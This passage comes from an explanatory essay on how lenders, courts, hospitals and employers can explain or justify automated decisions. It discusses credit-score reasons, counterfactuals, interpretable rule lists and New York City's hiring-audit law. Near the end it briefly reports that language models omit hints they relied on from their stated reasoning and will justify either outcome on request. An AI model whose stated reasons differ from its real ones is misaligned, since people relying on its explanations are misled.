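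### Little help from research

A lender with such a model has to choose a method for finding the reasons. A 2026 systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that academic literature trying to connect explanation methods with the law mostly fails to do so, according to *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog post by SmarterArticles. This finding concerns the research, so it does not show that lenders cannot comply.

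Two years earlier, the three reviewers and two colleagues found in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) that different areas of European law call for different properties in an explanation, and that existing methods do not fully provide them. A method that suits a product liability case may therefore be wrong for a refused borrower.

Lawyers are unsure too. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) reports how legal scholars responded to the kinds of explanation that current methods produce. Their views ranged from sceptical to optimistic, and the researchers could not identify any of the methods as complying with the GDPR. A month after the study came out, the Court of Justice ruled on the right to an explanation, and that ruling has given lawyers more guidance.

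Part of the difficulty is that engineers and lawyers look for different things. Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2025) point out that most research on explanation methods focuses on technical measurements and neglects compliance. Sovrano and colleagues found at least five definitions of "explanation" in the literature, each from a different school of philosophy. According to *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, explanation techniques can be too complex, too uncertain or too restricted for the conditions in which policymakers and the law operate.

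A lender could start from the legal requirements, as Sovrano and colleagues did. For the European letter, the lender's lawyer might ask for reasons that are faithful, brief and specific to the applicant. Its engineers could check whether the reasons generated for past refusals have those properties before the lender sends any letters.

### When the lender has only a score

None of this helps a lender that receives only the number 40 from the agency. Jankov and Piernot (2026) write in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation with the duty to explain often lacks the evidence it needs. Companies that use an outside AI service often log what they send and what they get back, but not the model version, settings or thresholds behind a particular result.

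The version matters because suppliers update their models. Suppose the agency later doubles the deduction for high debt from 10 points to 20. Under the version that refused the applicant, she would have scored 65 without the missed payment and got the loan. Under the new version, she would score only 55. If the lender reran her case on the new version to explain her refusal, the explanation would describe a rule the lender never applied to her.

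Model updates also create a second problem, which better records would not solve. An applicant who reapplies will be scored by the new version, so an accurate explanation of her old refusal could be bad advice. The letter should at least give the date of the assessment and warn her that the scoring may change.

Górski compares a bank that buys scores to a judge who consults an expert. The judge may nearly always follow the expert's opinion, but can't justify a ruling just by saying that the expert reached that conclusion. Górski likewise expects the bank to justify its decision with more than the score it bought. He also notes that firms sharing responsibility for a model may not know how it works outside their own part, because of trade secrets or poor communication.

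The best remedy is probably a better contract, one that requires the agency to send the main reasons and the model version with every score, keep old versions, and rerun disputed cases. Checking whether any single change would have reversed the refusal takes three extra scores for the loan model and 87 for a model with 87 yes-or-no features. This takes little computing, but an agency that charges per score may want to charge for these too.

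A small lender may be unable to insist on such terms. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised large technology companies' freedom to pass liability on to the firms that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and are worse placed to prevent harm. The committee was writing about Britain, but a small lender in Ohio or Kerala is unlikely to have more bargaining power. Regulators could make these terms compulsory for anyone who sells scores to lenders.

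### The applicant can't check the letter

The applicant cannot tell from reading the letter whether it is true, as with any after-the-fact explanation, and a lawyer might not be able to either. The scholars in *The explanation dialogues* were well informed about explainability in general, but some had gaps in their knowledge of the methods' technical properties.

She could test a counterfactual by paying off her debts and applying again, but that is expensive for someone who needed a loan. A second refusal would also prove little, because the agency might have changed its model or her income might have fallen in the meantime.

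A regulator with access to the stored model can check a counterfactual by running the model once. A list of principal reasons is harder to check because a different reference case can produce a different list, and both lists can be accurate. This is a good argument for including a counterfactual even where the law requires only reasons.

The regulator could check a random sample of letters instead of every one. Suppose it draws 60 and reruns the model with the change that each letter describes. If 5% of the lender's letters are false, the sample has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. The regulator should run the model itself, since a lender that sends false letters could also supply false reruns. Sampling would expose an unreliable lender, but an applicant outside the sample would still need a way to have her own case rerun.

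### Short enough to read

A short letter is easier to understand, but the applicant is also more likely to misread it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes attaching a card that states what the reader can and cannot conclude from the explanation. Writing a card involves working out mathematically what the explanation guarantees, then putting the result into plain language. The paper develops one card for counterfactuals in loan decisions and another for SHAP in medical diagnosis.

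A card for the refused applicant might confirm that lower debts would have been enough for approval if everything else had stayed the same. It might then warn her that the lender isn't promising to approve her next application, and that other facts may also have counted against her.

SHAP needs a stronger warning. If she paid off her debt, she would reach 60 points and get the loan, because the extra deduction for the combination would disappear too. But the Shapley value of her debt is −15, so she might expect to gain only 15 points and end up with 55, too few for approval. The researchers' card for SHAP therefore covers whether the numbers connect to the prediction, information they can provide only if the model has no strong interactions of this kind. They also show several SHAP explanations together so that readers can see how stable the numbers are.

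The researchers argue that such cards could help companies meet the AI Act's requirements. Górski is less hopeful about technical explanations that need instructions, because he thinks the instructions add another layer of bias. Whoever writes the card decides which misunderstandings to warn about, and a lender may prefer not to mention that its refusal could be wrong. An official template would reduce that risk. The lender could limit the letter to the reasons and a counterfactual, and put the card on a second page.

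### Could applicants game the score?

A single letter can reveal a small model's decisions. Anyone who reads the European draft letter and assumes that fixing a problem never lowers a score can work out the lender's decision for all eight kinds of applicant. A single letter would reveal little about a model with 87 features.

Some applicants could use what they learn to get approved without becoming safer borrowers. If "high debt" means more than 40% of income, someone at 41% could repay a little the day before applying and borrow it back the day after. If enough people did this, low debt would predict repayment less accurately, and the lender would make worse decisions about everyone.

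Besides keeping its scoring rule secret, a lender can make the rule harder to manipulate. Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight tested this approach in a large field experiment in Kenya, described in 2020. Their rule took account of how hard each kind of behaviour was to manipulate, and it did better than a rule built in the usual way. Genuine missed payments are already hard to hide, but a lender could apply the same idea to debt by measuring the average over six months, which is much harder to fake than the balance on one day.

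The risk that applicants will game the formula is therefore a better argument for keeping the complete formula private than for withholding the main reasons for one applicant's refusal. She will most likely respond to the letter by paying off her debts, and if she keeps them low, the lender should want her as a customer.

### Several systems, one refusal

Several programs may also contribute to the refusal. Suppose one program attached the missed payment to the applicant's file, the agency's model turned the file into a score, the lender's software applied the pass mark, and a language model wrote the letter. If the first program matched her to the wrong person, as Telangana's did with the rickshaw puller, the letter will cite someone else's missed payment even if the other three programs work perfectly.

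Jankov and Piernot describe AI-assisted decisions as chains of this kind, in which different organisations often control different parts. Gaps in the records add up along the chain. If each of the four programs left a complete record in 90% of cases, and the gaps were unrelated, an investigator could reconstruct only about 66% of decisions from start to finish.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes a "decision–action lineage", a record that follows a decision from the source data to its eventual effects. It includes a minimum set of facts at each stage and an entry for every handoff between AI agents. In the applicant's case, the first entry would show which two records the program had matched and on what evidence. Later entries would give the data the agency received, the model version, the score, the pass mark and the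 instructions for the letter.

With this record, an investigator could find the false match without understanding the agency's model. The record would not show how the model weighed the missed payment, so the lender would still need an explanation method for that step. Someone also has to collect the entries from every firm involved, and the lender is the obvious choice because the applicant may not have heard of the others.

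## Would interpretable models or outside testing protect people better?

A lender needs an explanation method only when nobody can read its model. Rudin therefore wants organisations to stop using black boxes for important decisions if a readable model would predict just as well. Some medical researchers would rather put the effort into testing. Górski wants lenders to defend a refusal on legal grounds instead of describing the model.

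### A ban with an exception

Rudin's *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a statement on US senator Chuck Schumer's website, proposes a rule for decisions that deeply affect someone's life. Organisations could use a black box for these decisions only if nobody could build an equally accurate interpretable model. The rule would cover at least bail, parole, home loans and many medical decisions. Rudin would allow exceptions for models that are always right and for answers that people can easily check.

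In an earlier version of the proposal, Rudin suggested that selling a black box could count as false advertising if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. She also offered a weaker rule that would let organisations keep their black boxes if they reported how accurate interpretable models are at the same task.

### Rule lists and additive models

A rule list is a series of if-then rules. The reader starts at the top and stops at the first rule that applies. Rudin's best-known example predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

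- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On records from Broward County, Florida, this list made both kinds of mistake about as often as COMPAS, the secret score in the Loomis case, which uses more than 130 entries. A program called CORELS found the list by making this total as small as possible:

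share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

The number λ is the penalty for each rule in the list. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. There are too many possible lists to try them all, but CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to eliminate most of them, and it finished in under a minute.

This result is a better argument against secrecy than against complexity. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and that its documentation suggests people could follow it if its owner published it. A readable model can still be objectionable. The list predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with no record, but anyone can see this and object.

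An additive model gives each feature its own points and adds them up. The points can follow any curve as the feature's value changes. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, uses the example of age. In a linear model, each extra year must change the predicted risk of reoffending by the same amount, but an additive model can let the risk fall with age and then level off.

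The invented loan model is not additive, because it deducts 10 extra points when a missed payment and high debt occur together. The closest additive formula, if all eight kinds of applicant count equally, is:

score = 82.5 − 20M − 15D − 5H

Each of the simpler formula's scores is 2.5 points too high or too low compared with the original model's. With the old cut-off of 60, it would wrongly refuse applicants with a missed payment and a short history, who would score 57.5. With a cut-off of 50, it would make the same decision as the original model in all eight cases. The lender could therefore switch to the simpler formula and show every applicant how many points each problem took off. Even with a readable model, the lender would still have to decide whom to compare an applicant with when it picked the main reasons for a US notice.

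### Are readable models as accurate?

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared several kinds of model on FICO loan records with 23 features. FICO had released the data for a 2018 competition on explaining black-box models. The competition's organisers did not believe that a model could be both interpretable and accurate on this data.

| Model | Correct predictions |
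|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% |
| Additive model with 11 features | 72.3% |
| Single decision tree with seven end points | About 72% |

Each model's results varied by around two percentage points between rounds of testing, so most of these differences mean little. Software found the small tree in about eight seconds.

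Rudin explains the result by noting that many good models can exist for the same data, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. Among loan applicants with identical records, some may repay and others default. If 30 out of 100 such applicants default, no formula that uses only those records can be right about more than 70 of them. Many formulas come close to such a limit, and some of them are likely to be simple.

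The mathematical version starts by assuming that every complex model has a simple one within some small distance δ, where distance measures how much their predictions differ. If k separate regions of radius δ fit inside the set of accurate models, each region contains a simple model, so at least k simple models are also accurate. The argument fails if simple models cannot come within δ of the complex ones, or if the set of accurate models is too small to hold even one such region.

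Rudin and colleagues write that many other datasets give very similar results, but they are leading advocates of interpretable models. The FICO data also seem to come from an unusually difficult group of borrowers, about half of whom defaulted. Rudin's claim that neural networks have made no progress on noisy problems is now harder to defend. In January 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables, beat tuned boosted trees on average across tables of up to 10,000 rows. That average covers many subjects, so it does not show how TabPFN would do on credit records.

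Small differences in accuracy can also matter. A gap of half a percentage point would be hard to detect when results vary by two points, but for a lender with 100,000 applicants it means 500 more wrong decisions. A regulator would therefore have to choose how large a gap still counts as "equally accurate."

### Images and text

Large neural networks do far better than simple models with images and language, where there is little noise to limit accuracy. A photo, for example, either contains a chair or it doesn't. Rudin does not claim that models small enough to fit on an index card can read X-rays.

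Researchers can still make some image networks easier to follow. One called ProtoPNet identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photo with stored parts of typical birds, scoring each comparison and adding up the scores. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports that networks of this kind were as accurate as unrestricted ones. A user can see which parts ProtoPNet matched, but nobody can follow how it calculates similarity, so the user can't tell whether it matched two wings because of their markings or because of the light. No comparable method exists for a large language model that recommends refusing a loan.

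### Equally accurate, but for different people

Freiesleben and colleagues point out that equally accurate models can disagree about the same person. If two models each misjudge 28% of applicants and share no mistakes, they disagree on 56% of applicants. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) presents such disagreement as a reason for caution about automating decisions with any one model.

The models also relied on different features. Rudin and colleagues scrambled the values of one feature at a time in the FICO data and measured how much worse each model became. The boosted trees depended most on a summary risk score, while logistic regression depended most on the share of their revolving credit that people were using. The two-layer additive model hardly used that share and depended most on the number of recent credit enquiries. Two lenders with equally accurate models could therefore send the same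 applicant different reasons for refusal, and each lender's reasons would correctly describe its own model.

Black boxes also give conflicting results, so banning them would not cause this problem, but it might make the problem easier to see. The program TreeFARMS can find every small decision tree with close to the best accuracy, and researchers have displayed 1,365 such trees for the COMPAS data. A lender could check how many of its good trees would approve an applicant and send cases with differing results to a loan officer. It could also choose the tree that refuses the fewest people for legally objectionable reasons.

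### Who has to prove that no readable model exists?

A lender that wanted to keep its black box would have to show that no equally accurate interpretable model was possible. CORELS can prove that no other rule list scores better on the formula it optimizes, given the same data and features. It can't rule out an equally accurate additive model, or a rule list that uses a feature nobody has thought of yet. A lender could search in good faith, find nothing, and still violate the requirement because someone else later found such a model.

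Searching for an interpretable model also takes skill, and Rudin accepts that many organisations have no analysts trained to build one. She also accepts that a broad ban could discourage companies from working in areas where machine learning would help society. She suggests paying developers a lump sum for a model that then becomes public. This could work for bail, where courts across a country need much the same model, but a bank has little reason to pay for a scorecard its competitors can use.

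The weaker rule avoids most of these problems, because a lender can report the accuracy of the readable models it tried without proving anything about those it didn't. The lender could still put little effort into building them. To prevent this, a regulator could set aside some of the lender's past cases for testing, let outside teams build readable models from the others, and publish the best model's accuracy next to the black box's. A lender would then find it hard to defend a black box that was not measurably more accurate.

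### The medical case for testing

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies people's moods. Doctors trust these drugs because patients do better with them. Theories about why a treatment should work have often been wrong, so London considers a plausible explanation weaker evidence than a good trial.

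Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued similarly in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current explanation methods cannot reassure a doctor about a decision for an individual patient, and that hospitals should instead rely on thorough validation, including on patients from elsewhere. A heat map can show which part of an image influenced a network's output without showing how the network used it. Rudin, who disagrees with them about black boxes, gives the example of a dog photo whose heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same.

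Testing a model in new places can reveal faults that a heat map leaves unclear. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine. Such a network may do well at the hospital that supplied its data and badly at one with different equipment.

But the comparison with drugs sets a high standard, because a drug trial measures what happens to patients who receive the drug, while many tests of AI only compare predictions with old records. The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk would have passed such a test. A trial in which some wards used the model and others did not could have revealed the danger. A lender can run a similar trial by approving a small random share of the people its model would refuse and seeing who repays. The lender loses money on those who default, but learns how many of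 the refusals were mistakes.

Even a perfect trial only measures how well a system works across a group. If it is right about 95% of patients, someone harmed by a mistake still needs to know whether the hospital entered the wrong data or a doctor should have overruled the result. This is less of a problem in medicine than in lending, because a patient who gets the wrong drug often fails to improve, and the doctor can try another. A borrower who is refused a loan cannot show that she would have repaid it, so a reason she can dispute may be her only way to correct the mistake.

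Testing also needs to be independent. In the same statement to the Senate, Rudin describes software that New York City's medical examiner used to analyse mixtures of DNA. After a federal judge ordered the release of its source code, concerns about its accuracy emerged, and the office eventually stopped using it. NIST already tests facial recognition programs from any developer who submits one, and Rudin wants it to do the same for other important systems.

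### New York City's experiment

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates about the tool.

The audit compares groups by sex, race and the two combined. If a tool advances 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the women's "impact ratio" is their selection rate divided by the men's, or 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied, though it might then face a discrimination claim under other laws.

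For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this comparison cannot reliably detect bias. They worked at Holistic AI, which carries out such audits. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, meaning the two shares are equal. But if men have the 20 highest scores and the employer interviews only those 20 applicants, no woman gets an interview.

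Few employers have published audits or notices. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search for those of 391 employers. The students found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. This does not show that the others broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a program's score and an interview equal weight can therefore argue that it needs no audit, even though a competitor that gives the same program's score slightly more weight does need one.

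Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. About 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. But 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants, which can change the result completely. In the example above, suppose the tool also assessed 50 people of unknown sex, all of them women. If it rejected all these women, women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150 and the impact ratio 0.53. If it advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios in the real audits could be below 0.8 under the worst assumption about every applicant with missing data, compared with 28% if those applicants resembled the known ones.

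Some audits revealed little about the tool. Auditors may use artificial test data when real data are too scarce, and in at least one case the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that contains hardly any data on its own applicants. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) traces part of the problem to the rules, which largely let the auditor decide how to access the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

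Enforcement was weak as well. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller's staff found at least 17 problems in 32 companies' published audits, where the city's consumer and worker protection department had found only one. Of the staff's test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% never reached the department. The department has accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it now has more money and staff, and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement.

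Most of these faults lie in how the city designed and enforced the law. It could require every employer that uses such software to send its audit to a public register, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend, and have the department choose the auditor. Even then, a rejected candidate would learn how the tool treats men and women on average, but not why it rejected her.

### Justifying the decision instead

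Górski starts from a distinction that philosophers of science draw between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they defend it. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, but other chemists judge it by the experiments. In credit, he treats the output of SHAP and LIME as an account of how a decision was reached, and he wants lenders to justify the decision. He reports that Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require a justification of automated decisions.

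As he describes it, such a justification could give reasons the model never used, because he does not require anyone to check that the model relied on the facts in the letter. If a lender's model refused an applicant because of her postcode, an employee could justify the refusal by citing a missed payment in her file, without writing anything false.

Górski does want some connection between the justification and how the scoring system works. He suggests that a language model could write justifications from the facts of the case and the output of explanation methods, with a layer of logical rules describing the system. He acknowledges that language models make things up, and Veldanda found that they will also justify either outcome if asked.

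A regulator could test justifications without looking inside the model. If a refusal letter gives a missed payment and high debts as sufficient grounds, the lender should refuse nearly everyone who has both, as happens in the invented loan model. If the lender's records show that it approved half of such applicants, something else decided the case, and the lender should have to say what. This check would catch the postcode lender if that lender approves enough people in other areas who have missed payments.

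### Aren't people black boxes too?

Psychologists have good evidence for Debevoise's point that people cannot fully account for their own decisions either. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked for their reasons. Language models do much the same when they use a hint but leave it out of their stated reasoning.

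Wright and colleagues point out that no law requires employers to disclose bias among human reviewers, so a candidate who asks to avoid the software cannot know whether she would do better with a person. That is a good reason to compare software with real recruiters rather than an ideal human. Banning a black box that is fairer than the recruiters it replaces would leave candidates worse off.

The difficulty of explaining human decisions is a weak reason to ask less of machines. A regulator can test a model by rerunning it on the same file with one fact changed, but this works poorly on a loan officer, who would remember the file. A model can also affect many more decisions. An applicant who meets a prejudiced loan officer can try another bank, but if three banks buy their scores from the same agency, she may get the same wrong answer from all of them. A person can also consider an unexpected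 fact, such as a hospital stay that explains a missed payment, while a model with no input for that fact can't take it into account.

### Which protection suits which decision?

For credit, bail and parole, organisations should use interpretable models unless they can show that a more complex model has a measurable advantage. The evidence for simple models is strongest in these areas, and the people affected have most to gain from being able to check the calculation. Rudin's reporting rule is a better way to achieve this than her ban, because a regulator can enforce it without deciding whether an equally good interpretable model could ever be built.

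Models that read X-rays and other medical images need testing, preferably in trials that measure what happens to patients. A readable model may still be useful for the last step. Rudin's laboratory worked with neurologists on a scorecard called 2HELPS2B, which estimates the risk of seizures in critically ill patients. Doctors look for a few warning signs in brain recordings, and the scorecard adds up the points. A lender could similarly have a language model read an applicant's bank statements and record whether she had missed a payment, then use a published scorecard to make the decision. The applicant could see what the language model had recorded and correct it, even though she could not follow how it read the statements.

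Hiring programs need audits because discrimination often shows up only across many candidates. A rejected woman who learns that the program marked her down for a gap in her employment cannot tell from her own case that it does this mostly to women. She also needs to know the reason, in case the program is wrong about the gap.

Justification works best when the law already fixes the grounds for a decision, as with welfare. In Telangana, a family told that they had lost their food subsidy for owning a car could have answered that they didn't own one, without needing to know how the software had matched the records. A credit score is a prediction, and no rule makes it right or wrong for one person. A lender can nearly always find something in the file to justify a refusal, so the applicant needs to know the reasons the model actually used.
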